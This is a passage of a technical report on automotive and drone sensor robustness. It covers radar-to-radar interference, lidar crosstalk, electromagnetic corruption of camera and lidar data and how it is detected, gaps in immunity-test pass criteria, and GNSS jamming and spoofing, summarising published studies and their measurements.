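The formula is only a rough guide at very short distances, and the main beam of an airport radar normally passes well above the road. Still, the table suggests that 30 V/m covers most ordinary traffic with a margin. A car can meet stronger fields near a powerful transmitter or if someone puts a phone or radio right next to a control unit. According to Interference Technology, approval authorities may ask for higher levels, partly to allow for small differences between cars. The 07 series includes radar-like pulses, which the 2019 test did not.

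Testing one frequency at a time is harder to justify as a representation of road conditions. Two signals of 30 V/m at different frequencies have a combined strength of about 42 V/m, and when their peaks coincide, the field is twice that of a single signal. Electronic circuits can also mix the signals. For example, signals at 450 and 470 MHz can produce a disturbance at the difference of 20 MHz, which may be much closer to the frequencies that a sensor uses internally and would not appear in a test with either signal alone.

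Testing every pair of frequencies would take far too long. With 100 test frequencies there are 4,950 pairs, which at 2 s each would need almost three hours of irradiation for every operating state and antenna direction. Testing one frequency at a time also makes it much easier to trace a fault to a particular cable or component. Engineers could use the susceptibility curve to choose a few risky pairs, such as two frequencies at which the car only just passed.

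The test car is also clean and usually new. A wet radar cover leaves the radar less margin against interference in its circuits, and corrosion can loosen a cable shield's electrical contact over the years. A laboratory could check the effect of water with little extra effort by wetting the radar cover and repeating the test at the frequencies where the margin was smallest.

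## Interference between radars and between lidars

The immunity tests on whole cars leave out signals from other cars' radars. The harm from such a signal depends largely on how the receiving radar uses radio waves to measure distance.

### How a radar measures distance and speed

Most car radars are frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radars. They transmit chirps, signals whose frequency rises steadily for some microseconds. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. The receiver mixes the echo with the outgoing signal and obtains a tone at the difference between the two, the beat frequency f. If the chirp rises at a rate S, the distance to the object is

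R = c·f/(2S)

With a chirp that rises by 26 MHz every microsecond, a beat frequency of 10.4 MHz means that the object is 60 m away.

The radar finds speed by comparing successive chirps. If a car approaches at 10 m/s and the chirps start 27.4 µs apart, the car moves 0.27 mm between chirps. The round-trip path shortens by about a seventh of the 3.9 mm wavelength, which shifts the phase of the tone by about 50 degrees. A first Fourier transform sorts the samples of each chirp by distance, and a second sorts a series of chirps, called a frame, by speed. This produces a map in which each object appears as a peak at its distance and speed.

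### Noise and ghost targets

A chirp from another radar goes through the same mixer. If it rises at a different rate from the radar's own chirp, the difference frequency sweeps through the receiver's band and out again. With an interfering chirp rising at 36 MHz/µs, for example, the difference frequency would cross a 25 MHz band in 2.5 µs, about an eighth of a 19 µs chirp. Such a short burst contains many frequencies, so the Fourier transform spreads it over all distances and the noise floor rises.

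If a chirp from another car's radar rises at the same rate as the radar's own, the difference frequency is constant, as it is for an echo, and the radar may report an object that does not exist. Such a chirp arriving 0.4 µs after the radar starts its own produces a ghost target at 60 m, regardless of how far away the other car is.

Another radar creates a ghost target only if its chirps stay closely aligned in time with the receiver's own for much of the frame. For a receiver that accepts beat frequencies up to 25 MHz, they must arrive within about 1 µs of the start of its own chirps, which is less than 4 percent of the 27.4 µs cycle. In *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars*, Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026) nevertheless expect interference between similar chirps to be common, because manufacturers use only a limited number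 of settings.

### Why the interfering signal is so strong

An echo has to travel out and back, while interference travels one way. Suppose two identical radars transmit with power P through antennas of gain G at wavelength λ. The power that one receives directly from the other at distance r is

P_direct = P·G²·λ²/((4π)²·r²)

The echo from a target at distance R is

P_echo = P·G²·λ²·σ/((4π)³·R⁴)

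where σ, the radar cross-section, is an area that expresses how strongly the target reflects. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

P_echo/P_direct = σ·r²/(4π·R⁴)

If a car with a radar cross-section of 10 m² and an interfering radar are both 50 m away, the car's echo has about 1/3,100 the power of the interfering signal, or −35 dB (every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power). The interfering radar would have to be 2.8 km away for its signal to be as weak as the echo.

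Signal processing counters this deficit because an echo builds up in one cell of the distance-speed map, while noise-like interference spreads over the whole map. With 472 samples in each of 512 chirps, the map has about 240,000 cells, so the echo gains 54 dB on the interference and ends up 19 dB above it. Detecting 90 percent of targets with one false alarm per million samples requires a margin of about 10 dB, according to *Radar Congestion Study* (Buller, Wilson and colleagues, 2018).

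One interferer would therefore not hide the car at 50 m. But the margin would be only 7 dB for the same car at 100 m, and 6 dB for a pedestrian at 50 m with an assumed cross-section of 0.5 m². These figures are for interference that stays in the receiver's band throughout. If it is in the band for an eighth of the time, the margins are 9 dB larger, which helps to explain why today's radars mostly work.

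### Early warnings

The first study of interference between two car radars dates from 1975 and suggested changing frequency to avoid it, according to *Gesamtbewertung und Empfehlung für Standardisierung* (Borngräber, John and colleagues, 2022), the final assessment of the German industry project IMIKO-Radar. Manufacturers had little reason to act while there were few radars on the road.

The European project MOSARIM (2010 to 2012) was the first systematic investigation of interference between radars. Its partners tested radars against one another and ranked possible countermeasures. They sorted the effects by whether the noise increased by less than 2 dB, 2 to 10 dB or more than 10 dB, but kept even this coarse classification confidential.

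Buller and colleagues, working for NHTSA, simulated a car following another on a two-lane road while oncoming cars, 15 m apart on average, used the same type of radar. The interference was about 30 dB stronger than the echo from a reference target 175 m away. The distance at which the radar could establish a lasting track of the car ahead fell to 11 percent of its normal value. When the interference came from overtaking traffic and reached the radar only after reflecting off the car ahead, the tracking distance did not change. The simulated radars had no specific countermeasures, so the drop to 11 percent is a measure of the loss that countermeasures have to prevent, not an estimate of how 2018 cars performed.

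### Measurements with up to 30 interfering radars

*Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (Longman, Mardiks and colleagues, May 2026) provides much more direct evidence. The General Motors team first simulated a six-lane motorway with 49, 143 or 334 vehicles. Equipped cars had one long-range front radar, that radar plus two at the rear corners, or seven radars covering all sides. The team varied the share of cars with radar and counted how often the radar under test detected its target.

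Without countermeasures, detection stayed above 95 percent in light traffic but fell below 20 percent in the worst cases with many equipped cars. Medium traffic was worse than dense traffic because vehicles in dense traffic block more of each other's signals. Only 23 of the 334 vehicles in the densest scene had a clear line of sight to the test car, compared with 33 of 143 in the medium one.

The team then exposed real radars to arrays of small, short-range ones. In an anechoic chamber, 30 interferers stood 7 m from the radar under test, along with a metal reflector with a cross-section of 10 m². Outdoors, the team placed the interferers closer to compensate for their low power. A transmitter 121 times weaker than a long-range radar delivers the same power from one-eleventh of the distance, so arrays at 5, 10 and 15 m represented long-range radars at 55, 110 and 165 m.

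| Test | Radar | Interferers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber | A, an engineering sample | 5, 15, 30 | Noise floor rises by 2.5, 5 and 8 dB |
| Chamber | B, an advanced radar under evaluation | 5, 15, 30 | Reflector's signal-to-noise ratio falls by about 1, 2.5 and 4 dB |
| Outdoors | A | 15 | Noise floor rises by 6.5 dB, which shortens the calculated range by 31 percent |
| Outdoors | B | 30 | Maximum detection range falls from 200 to 80 m |

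The outdoor results for radar A differed from the team's simulation by at most 1.5 dB. This supports the model of how noise builds up, but the comparison covered only 15 interferers and did not include the detection rates in heavy traffic.

Because echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, noise has a weaker effect on range. An 8 dB rise makes the noise more than six times as strong but shortens the range by only 37 percent. By the same rule, radar B's drop from 200 to 80 m corresponds to a loss of 16 dB, far more than the 4 dB it lost to 30 interferers in the chamber. The difference is likely due to the waveforms. Outdoors, the last ten interferers used chirps similar to radar B's own, and the signal-to-noise ratio of a reflector at 60 m dropped most sharply when the team switched these on. The number of nearby radars is therefore a poor measure of interference severity unless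 testers also state how similar their signals are to those of the radar under test.

Even dissimilar signals could hide distant objects. A target at 180 m began to fade with seven interferers active and disappeared once twelve were active, before any of the radars with similar signals were turned on.

The failure depends heavily on the detection threshold. A third radar, Radar C, used a fixed threshold, and when the noise rose above it, the radar listed many objects in a nearly empty chamber. Radar B, which adapts its threshold to the surrounding noise, listed no such false objects but missed some weak real ones. The same interference can thus make one car brake unnecessarily and another miss a real object. Missed objects are harder to notice, since a shorter object list could also mean that the road is emptier. A radar could warn the rest of the system by reporting its noise level along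 with its detections.

At 108 km/h, a drop in detection range from 200 m to 80 m cuts a car's warning of a stationary obstacle from 6.7 s to 2.7 s. With the braking and delay assumed in the section on hidden road users, the car needs about 71 m to stop, so it could still avoid the obstacle, but only by braking hard almost at once. Longman and colleagues did not test whether a complete car would brake in time, or whether its cameras would make up for the lost range.

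### Testing without a standard

A laboratory test needs a radar, a reflector at a known distance and a controllable source of interference. It mainly measures the rise in noise, the loss of signal-to-noise ratio, the detection rate and the number of false objects. Radar A recorded its raw samples, so Longman and colleagues could trace the interference from a few disturbed samples in each chirp to bands of noise in the final map. Radars B and C supplied only finished detections.

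Buller and colleagues proposed a five-vehicle track test in which a receiver measures the interference reaching the test car. The test would check the predicted power levels without depending on any one manufacturer's signal processing.

Manufacturers told the same team in 2017 that they did only limited testing, typically of one radar against one other. Carmakers largely left the matter to their suppliers. Microwave Journal's *Automotive Radar Sensors Must Address Interference Issues* pointed out that in 2016 the European standards for 77 and 79 GHz car radars limited emissions but did not mention resistance to interference.

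No standard test exists yet, according to Lindholmen Science Park's *Methods for Testing Automotive Radar Interference (MeTARI)*. This Swedish-American project, planned for 2025 and 2026, aims to define a laboratory method with reproducible interference and to brief Euro NCAP and NHTSA on it. MOSARIM had already set out to build a standard "norm interferer", according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). A single standard signal makes results comparable, but radar B's results suggest that it could badly underestimate the effect on radars that use a different waveform. A useful standard would therefore include at least one interferer matched to the radar under test.

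### Countermeasures and their costs

Buller and colleagues estimated how much several countermeasures reduce interference. The right-hand column combines their comments with those of Bazzi, Borngräber and their colleagues.

| Countermeasure | Reduction | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Find and repair disturbed samples | 3–20 dB | Loses part of the echo and may fail against digital radars |
| Combine several antennas to listen in narrow directions | 5–10 dB | Needs more antennas, and helps little if the interferer is in line with the target |
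| Agree on polarisation, the orientation of the radio wave | 10–15 dB | Needs an industry agreement, and bumpers and reflections rotate the wave |
| Separate bands for forward- and rear-facing radars | 60–80 dB | Needs an industry agreement and leaves each radar less bandwidth |

Repairing samples works well against ordinary chirps because these disturb only a short part of each measurement. If the radar deletes the disturbed part, it also loses the echo's energy there. Deleting an eighth of the samples reduces that energy by 0.6 dB and the radar's range by about 3 percent. Deleting half reduces them by 3 dB and 16 percent, so the loss is greatest in dense traffic, where the method is needed most. Borngräber and colleagues warn that sample repair may fail altogether against newer digital radars, which fill their whole band at every moment and may leave no clean samples from which to reconstruct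 the echo.

Less bandwidth also makes the distance measurement coarser. A radar with bandwidth B can separate two objects only if their distances from the radar differ by at least c/(2B), where c is the speed of light. This minimum is 1 m at 150 MHz and 0.1 m at 1.5 GHz.

Varying the timing of the chirps mainly helps against ghosts, because a false target that appears at a different distance with each chirp does not build up into a peak. Longman and colleagues found almost no benefit in their simulation, but they had already given each radar random settings, so lasting matches were rare. Their result is therefore weak evidence about traffic in which many cars have the same model of radar. Their most effective method assigned each radar its own slots in time and frequency. This requires all radars to share a clock. If they do so through satellite navigation, jamming the satellite signal could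 also weaken their protection against interference.

Radars can also change frequency without coordination. Bazzi and colleagues calculated how well this would work for future 140 GHz radars on a busy six-lane motorway. They counted a frame as lost when other radars disturbed at least 5 percent of its chirps, and three lost frames in a row as a failure. Choosing a new random frequency for every chirp gave by far the best results when the band was wide. In a narrow band, it could be worse than changing once per frame, because it spreads the collisions evenly over all frames, while changing once per frame leaves some frames clean. With less than 1.5 GHz to share and more than 20 possible interferers, the probability of failure was well above 50 percent with either method.

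Failures became about ten times rarer when the radars transmitted 25 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. If a radar does this by sending half as many chirps, it also collects half the echo energy, which is again a loss of 3 dB.

A radar can also change frequency only when necessary. Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar*, simulated two ways of doing this. In the first, radars listen between frames and switch frequency if they detect another radar. In the second, they switch only after a fifth of their chirps have been disturbed. For front radars, listening worked better in a wide band because the radar can react before a frame is lost. In a narrow band, waiting for interference worked better because it avoids unnecessary switches to frequencies that are probably just as busy.

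These methods don't help a radar when no free frequencies are left. The corner radars in these simulations use chirps 1.5 GHz wide, and only three of those fit side by side in today's band from 76 to 81 GHz. Both simulations give all radars of the same type identical chirps and leave out sample repair, so the failure rates are better suited to comparing methods than to predicting performance on the road.

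It is unclear how many cars already use such methods, because manufacturers rarely publish this information. Miccoli and colleagues think a fixed frequency is probably typical of radars on the market. Borngräber and colleagues, most of whom work for radar manufacturers, describe random changes of frequency and timing as established practice at some companies. Both may be right, since the second claim covers only some companies.

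### Crosstalk between lidars

If another lidar's pulse arrives while a lidar's receiver is active, the lidar processes it as its own echo. This crosstalk adds a false point to the point cloud, at a distance calculated from the wrong starting time. The pulse can arrive directly from the other sensor or reflect off a surface that both illuminate. *Robo3D* (2023), a benchmark of corrupted lidar data, describes noisy points that often appear in the area between the sensors and imitates them by moving a random share of the points a long way. Crosstalk is less of a threat than radar interference because a lidar usually receives light only from the narrow direction in which it has just fired. Radio fields that disturb a lidar's electronics are a separate problem.

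The simplest test is to record a fixed scene with each lidar running alone and then with all of them running together. *ShanghaiTech Mapping Robot is All You Need* (2024) did this for the sensors on a mapping robot, comparing the average and spread of the distances measured in each direction. Two Robosense Bpearl units and a Livox Avia produced stray points behind a wall or below the floor. The other lidars' precision did not change, and the affected ones still detected every real object with plenty of good points.

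Stray points matter more when the target consists of only a few points. In *SSCATeR* (2025), a study of software that detects small drones, crosstalk accounted for 20 of one neural network's 106 false detections (19 percent) and 33 of another's 332 (10 percent). The team attributed no missed drones to crosstalk. Direct crosstalk created far more stray points than reflected crosstalk but caused fewer of the false detections. Points from direct crosstalk were much brighter than those from a drone, while points from reflected crosstalk were about as bright as a drone's.

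These percentages are shares of the false detections, so they do not measure how often crosstalk corrupts a point. That rate would be more useful for setting up simulations, but it depends on how many lidars are nearby and which way they face. Public measurements from traffic are scarce.

The main remedy is to give each lidar's light a recognisable pattern. A lidar could, for example, send two pulses separated by a randomly changing gap and accept only echoes with the same gap. *Parallel random LiDAR with spatial multiplexing of a many-mode laser* (2023) describes a lidar that uses randomly fluctuating light. The receiver compares the incoming signal with a record of what it sent and finds the delay at which the two match. When the researchers mixed the echoes of two channels, both distances stood out clearly, although the power of the fluctuations had doubled. Light from other lidars no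 longer creates false points, but it adds noise, which would hide the faintest echoes first if many lidars were in view.

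## Electromagnetic corruption of camera and lidar data

Cameras and lidars work with light, but their cables and circuits can still pick up radio interference. The detection software may then receive an image with coloured stripes, or a point cloud with a car missing, and process it like any other input. Most of the evidence comes from security researchers who caused the interference on purpose.

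### How a stripe gets into an image

Each pixel of a colour camera measures only one colour. In the usual layout, rows of green and red pixels alternate with rows of blue and green ones. The sensor sends the image row by row, and the processor estimates the two missing colours of each pixel from its neighbours, a step called demosaicing.

Interference on the cable can turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. To reveal such errors, many cameras send each row with a checksum, a number calculated from the row's data. *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the processor commonly discards a faulty row and moves the rows below it up. The processor then treats a blue-and-green row as a green-and-red one, so demosaicing produces the wrong colours, typically a purple tint. The tint continues down the image until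 the loss of another row realigns the pattern. If rows 100 and 160 are lost, a tinted stripe runs from row 100 to row 158, and everything below it is two rows too high.

The checksum works here, but it only protects single rows. Unless the processor also reports how many rows it discarded, the detector receives a normal-sized image with no sign of a fault.

Interference can also change the voltages before the sensor turns them into numbers. The sensor then calculates the checksum from the corrupted values, so the data passes the check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, produced semi-transparent red, green and blue bands without losing any rows. They think the interference probably acted on the pixels directly but have not yet established the mechanism.

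### Missed and invented objects

The 2024 team photographed 94 street scenes from a bridge, each with and without interference in quick succession. It added 85 image pairs from an earlier study, which had photographed traffic pictures on a monitor. The table shows results for three detectors that the team had trained further on undisturbed images from these sets. Each cell has one figure per image set.

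| Detector | Average precision, undisturbed | Average precision, disturbed | Images with an error caused by interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 67.6%, 69.9% | 50.5%, 42.8% | 28%, 41% |
| YOLOv8 | 68.0%, 81.9% | 31.1%, 37.3% | 60%, 61% |
| Co-DETR | 90.3%, 89.1% | 88.4%, 87.7% | 5%, 7% |

Missed objects were by far the most common error. The counts for all three detectors add up to 274 missed objects and 49 reported objects that were not there. Of those 49, 34 were trucks that YOLOv8 reported in the street images.

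The team suggests that Co-DETR held up well because it is a transformer, a type of neural network that relates distant parts of an image to each other. That cannot be the whole explanation, because DETR, another transformer, lost half its average precision in a later experiment with simulated stripes.

The rainbow bands also mainly caused missed detections. Across 93 street scenes shown on a screen, recall fell by 16 to 21 percentage points for four small YOLO detectors, by 4 points for DETR and by less than 1 point for Faster R-CNN. YOLOv8's precision rose from 0.736 to 0.810 while its recall fell from 0.750 to 0.555, so a tester who counted only false detections would have recorded an improvement. Faster R-CNN performed much better with these bands than with the purple stripes. A detector that tolerates one pattern may therefore fail with another, although the two studies used different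 images and versions of the detector.

### Effects on traffic scenes

*Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) added simulated stripes to images from a set of 10,000 driving scenes and tested three networks that detect vehicles and mark the drivable area. The table shows the drop in average precision for vehicles relative to undisturbed images, averaged over the three networks.

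| Road | 1–6 stripes | 7–12 stripes | 13–20 stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street | 10% | 36% | 59% |
| Residential street | 12% | 38% | 61% |
| Motorway | 22% | 53% | 71% |

Liao and colleagues suggest that cluttered city scenes force the networks to use finer details, which makes them less sensitive to stripes. Another possible reason is that vehicles on motorways are often further away, so a single stripe can cover a whole vehicle, but the study does not separate the results by object size. Liao and colleagues also report that snow scenes were least affected, but their figures support this only for the middle level of severity.

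The score for the drivable area fell much less, by 13 to 14 percent at the highest level, but a small average loss can include dangerous errors. In one example, the network marked the oncoming lane as drivable after the stripes appeared. In another, the drivable area shrank sharply. The study does not report how often either happened. In the second example, the network's focus on the road dropped even with mild corruption and partly recovered as the number of stripes rose, so testing only at the highest level could miss a problem.

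Youqian Zhang of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University co-wrote all these camera studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

### Corrupted lidar data

A lidar times its echoes electronically, so interference in the receiver can change the measured distances. In *EMI-LiDAR*, Bhupathiraju, Sheldon and colleagues (2023) observed points that scattered at random and flat surfaces that appeared wavy. They extrapolated these effects to stronger distortions than any they had produced in the laboratory and applied them to KITTI recordings. The share of objects that the detection software classified correctly fell below 50 percent.

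In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial lidars and found that distance errors alone did little harm to object detection. With random errors of up to 10 cm, the largest they could produce reliably, five object detectors kept more than 92 percent of their average precision on KITTI.

Missing points were much more serious. In slow driving trials with the interference source no more than a few metres away, the detector missed the target car in 603 of 700 frames. These frames came from only ten runs, so they are not 700 independent tests. Interference also added over 16,000 false points to one lidar's point cloud and shut down two lidar models until someone restarted them.

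The shutdowns were a side effect of self-protection. A lidar monitors its temperature, supply voltage and motor. It keeps running with a warning after a minor fault and switches off after a serious one. If interference corrupts the monitoring signals, a lidar with no fault can shut itself down.

*Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) describes accidental electromagnetic interference on a public road. One of the trucks used to collect data had a lidar with faulty shielding. As the truck passed a mobile phone mast, the lidar produced scattered false points for about 10 seconds, during which a truck at 80 km/h covers about 220 m. According to the study, software may mistake false points for objects and brake hard.

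### Making disturbed images without a transmitter

Producing thousands of images with real interference is slow and expensive, so large test sets need a software model. *Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes one that deletes chosen rows from a raw image, moves the remaining rows up, fills the space at the bottom and then demosaics the result.

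To check the model, they photographed 100 pictures with and without interference and identified the rows the camera had lost. They then deleted the same rows from the undisturbed photographs. Like the index used earlier for artificial dirt, the similarity index in the table equals 1 for identical images.

| Images compared | Raw data | After demosaicing |
|---|---|---|
| Real disturbance and model with the same rows deleted | 0.9 | 0.80 |
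| Real disturbance and model with random rows deleted | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Two undisturbed photographs of the same picture | 0.9 | 0.87 |

For raw data, the model matches the real disturbance as closely as two ordinary photographs match each other. The match is worse after demosaicing, because real interference also adds noise, which demosaicing amplifies into coloured dots. The mismatch grows with the number of stripes, so the model is least realistic for severe interference.

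Average precision fell by similar amounts on real and simulated images, and statistical tests found no significant difference. The team's conclusion that the effects are indistinguishable is too strong, because a test can fail to find a difference when it has too little data. A stronger check would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and show that the actual difference is smaller.

Most public driving recordings contain finished colour images, not raw data. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues used a neural network to reconstruct the raw data, but this conversion alone typically lowered performance by 5 to 20 percent. Liao and colleagues avoid the conversion by swapping colour values between neighbouring rows of the finished image. Their method passed a similar comparison on the same 100 pictures, although it does not reproduce the upward shift or the noise. *Out of Sight, Out of Track*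 (2026) uses stripes with adjustable positions and widths, so that an optimiser can search for the pattern that most disrupts object tracking. This search helps find worst cases, but its failure rate cannot be used to estimate the effect of typical interference.

For lidar, Jin and colleagues add a random error to each measured distance and leave the direction unchanged. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit includes a related camera fault, incomplete demosaicing, which makes images look pixelated. As with other fault injection, none of these models can predict how often a radio field would cause the damage.

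### Detecting interference with pixels that see no light

Interference is hard to recognise from the picture alone, because a coloured stripe may be part of the scene. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, detect it using "optically black" pixels instead. Many sensors have a few columns of these pixels under an opaque cover to measure the signal level in darkness. Their values should stay almost constant whatever is in front of the camera.

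The detector calculates the standard deviation of the black pixels' values in each image and reports interference if the result exceeds a threshold. Across the tests, the standard deviation averaged 1.5 without interference and 40.4 with it. The best threshold was between 3.0 and 5.8, depending on the sensor.

When each disturbed image was compared with each undisturbed one, the disturbed image had the higher standard deviation in 98.0 to 99.6 percent of pairs. At the threshold where false alarms and misses were equally frequent, both rates were 0.9, 1.2, 2.7 and 4.2 percent for the four sensors tested. Calculating the standard deviation took about 0.14 milliseconds per image on a small computer. A neural network was almost perfectly accurate but needed 100 to 200 milliseconds per image, too long for a camera that takes 30 images a second.

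At that frame rate, a false-alarm rate of 2.7 percent means about 49 false alarms a minute. The team suggests combining several images. If the system raised an alarm only after three positive images in a row, and the errors were independent, a camera would cause a false alarm about every half hour. A car with 13 such cameras would still have a false alarm roughly every two minutes, so the system would need a higher threshold or a longer run of images.

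The team also calculates that the chance of missing interference in 30 consecutive images is practically zero. This again assumes independent errors, which is doubtful because interference too weak to cross the threshold in one image will probably be too weak in the next.

Most sensors do not output the values of their black pixels, so the team simulated them by covering ordinary pixels with opaque material. Manufacturers would have to provide access to the black pixels or build in the check themselves. The team took its measurements in a laboratory, and a car's own electronics might cause more false alarms. The black pixels stopped reacting as the source moved away, but by then the visible stripes had also disappeared.

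As a simpler remedy for discarded rows, the processor could count them and pass the number to the rest of the system. This would not reveal the rainbow bands, which involve no lost rows.

### Checking a point cloud for scattered points

*Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* uses the fact that neighbouring points on a real object usually have similar distances. It divides the lidar's view into small cells and calculates for each cell

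I = (N/W) · Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(rᵢ − r̄)(rⱼ − r̄) / Σᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)²

Here N is the number of points, rᵢ is the distance of point i, r̄ is the average distance, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the pair of points i and j, and W is the sum of these weights. If only adjacent points count, four points in a row at 10, 10, 30 and 30 m, as two objects might produce, give I = 0.33. The same distances in the order 10, 30, 10, 30 give −1, although their overall spread is the same. The method also gives more weight to cells with unusually weak echoes, and then averages over all cells.

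The score dropped clearly while the truck passed the mast. A low cut-off, applied to about 82,800 frames from more than 10,000 miles of driving, flagged some 16,000 frames with real noise and 250 without. Nearly all the noise came from rain, fog and dust, so a low score does not show that interference was the cause. Nobody checked the remaining frames for noise, so the detection rate is unknown. The method would probably miss false points that form a compact, object-like cluster.

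### Retraining and shielding

Developers can also train detectors on corrupted images. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues retrained three detectors on 700 images and tested them on 300 others. The table shows average precision.

| Detector | Undisturbed images | Stripes, before retraining | Stripes, retrained on undisturbed images | Stripes, retrained on striped images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
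| YOLOX | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Training on striped images helped every detector, but none fully recovered. Under a stricter matching rule, YOLOX kept 91 percent of its original performance after retraining, up from 79 percent before. The study highlights the 91 percent figure, but it does not report how the retrained detectors performed on undisturbed images, so retraining may have made them less accurate on those. The test stripes also came from the same software model as the training stripes.

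Shielding keeps out much of the interference, but it needs openings for the lens and cables, and it adds weight and cost. Jin and colleagues disturbed commercial lidars, which normally undergo immunity tests before sale.

### What a pass criterion can miss

Established immunity tests mainly check for visible malfunctions, such as an unexpected warning or a frozen display. The table is for a test that equipment fails only if it shuts down or displays a warning.

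| Effect of the field | Would the test notice? |
|---|---|
| Discarded image rows | Only if the processor reports them |
| Rainbow bands | No, unless the sensor has a separate check such as black pixels |
| Lidar distance errors of a few centimetres | Probably not |
| Missing or false lidar points | Only if self-diagnosis treats them as a fault |
| Lidar shutdown | Yes |

A camera could pass such a test even if every image it delivered was striped. The car would show no warning and its object list would keep updating, but a pedestrian might be missing from the list. The studies above suggest that missing objects are the most likely kind of silent failure.

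Testers can find such failures by placing known objects in front of the sensors and comparing the object lists with the field on and off. They should count missing, falsely detected and misplaced objects and log any discarded rows. A still scene is enough because the test concerns only the sensors and the detector. At 30 images a second, testing each frequency for the usual 2 seconds would provide 60 images to compare.

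Manufacturers could object that such failures are unlikely on the road. The field weakens with distance, and in experiments that caused these effects on purpose, the source was at most a few metres away and often much closer. The camera experiments mostly used small modules connected to hobby computers, which are probably easier to disturb than shielded automotive cameras. Jin and colleagues did not test a commercial automated vehicle, where other sensors might make up for the loss. In their simulations of distance errors, detectors that combined lidar with a camera generally did better than lidar-only detectors.

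These are good reasons not to treat the laboratory failure rates as road risks, but weaker reasons for leaving silent failures out of the pass criterion, since a test of the complete car would show whether the shielding and fusion work. The fusion design that merged finished detections was the least robust of the three that Jin and colleagues tested, and all three had undisturbed camera images to rely on. A field that reaches both sensors could remove that advantage, and neither lidar nor radar can replace a camera for reading the colour of a traffic light. Shielding can also fail in a single vehicle even if the approved design is sound, as happened with the lidar near the phone mast, so cars need a way to detect corrupted data after they leave the factory.

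## Tests of drones under interference and with hidden obstacles

A car that detects corrupted sensor data can brake to a stop, but a drone has to keep flying until it lands. If a multirotor switches off its motors, it falls. To hover in place or land somewhere safe, it may need the sensors that have just failed.

Drones also tend to be easier to disturb, because shielding adds weight and shortens the flight. Kubacki, Przesmycki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation on Electromagnetic Compatibility of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Electromagnetic Environment*, point out that popular models have non-metallic housings and unshielded motor cables. A typical drone carries gyroscopes, accelerometers, a compass, a barometer and a GPS receiver, and exchanges data with a ground station by radio, as Rout and Kumar (2025) describe in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*.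 The compass, GPS receiver and radio link must pick up weak external fields to work, so manufacturers cannot shield them completely.

### Why satellite navigation is fragile

Engineers express weak signals in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt. A GPS signal reaches the ground at about −128.5 dBm, which is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ W. A 1 W transmitter starts at 30 dBm, and over a distance d in free space its signal weakens by

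L = 20·log₁₀(4πd/λ)

decibels, where λ is the wavelength. For the main civilian GPS signal, λ is 0.19 m, so the loss over 1 km is about 96 dB and the transmitter's signal arrives at about −66 dBm. It is then 62 dB stronger than the satellite's, the factor of more than a million from the first section. A receiver can recover some tens of decibels because it knows the code in the satellite signal, but usually not all 62.

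Altitude increases a drone's exposure to interference. Buildings often block a distant transmitter's signal before it reaches a car, but a drone at 100 m usually has a clear line of sight to the transmitter. The drone's upward-facing antenna gives some protection against signals from below.

Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position and normally reports that it has none. Spoofing imitates the signals, which makes the receiver calculate a false position. The difference matters for testing because a spoofed receiver may give no warning that its position is wrong.

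Most commercial drones respond to the loss of GPS with a fixed routine, either hovering in place or returning home, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026). But a drone cannot find its way home without another source of position, and a hovering drone drifts with the wind unless a camera or another sensor measures its movement over the ground.

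*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a silent failure. In a simulated flight with the widely used ArduPilot software, a slowly growing error in the spoofed GNSS position displaced a drone by up to 5.6 m. The reported displacement stayed at zero and no built-in alarm went off. A simulated camera that measured the drone's position relative to a known reference tracked the drift to within 4 to 7 cm, but its accuracy fell sharply once the drone left the area it covered.

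Comparing several drones with one another did not reveal the spoofing error, because the distances between them stay the same if they all receive the same false shift. In a simulated group of eight, four drones with an independent position reference were enough to correct the other four, reducing their error from 10.1 m to 0.39 m. A useful spoofing test therefore needs a reference that does not depend on satellites, both to detect the fault and to measure how far the drone has actually moved.

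### Satellite signals in a chamber and outdoors

The most repeatable test takes place in a shielded chamber. A signal generator produces the signals that a receiver would pick up at a chosen place and time, and testers weaken them, add noise or introduce a false position. Because the testers know the correct position at every moment, they can measure the receiver's error directly. The shielding keeps the signals from reaching other users.

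A stationary drone in a chamber has the same problem as a car on rollers, because its accelerometers measure no turns while its receiver indicates a flight across a city. Testers can feed matching inertial data into the flight controller, but this leaves the real inertial sensors untested.

Outdoor trials avoid this problem but need official permission, because jamming can affect aircraft, ships and phone networks. The largest is Jammertest, held every September on the Norwegian island of Andøya. In 2025 it attracted 360 participants from 120 organisations, according to heise online's *ESA tests GNSS resilience during jamming test in the Arctic* (2025).

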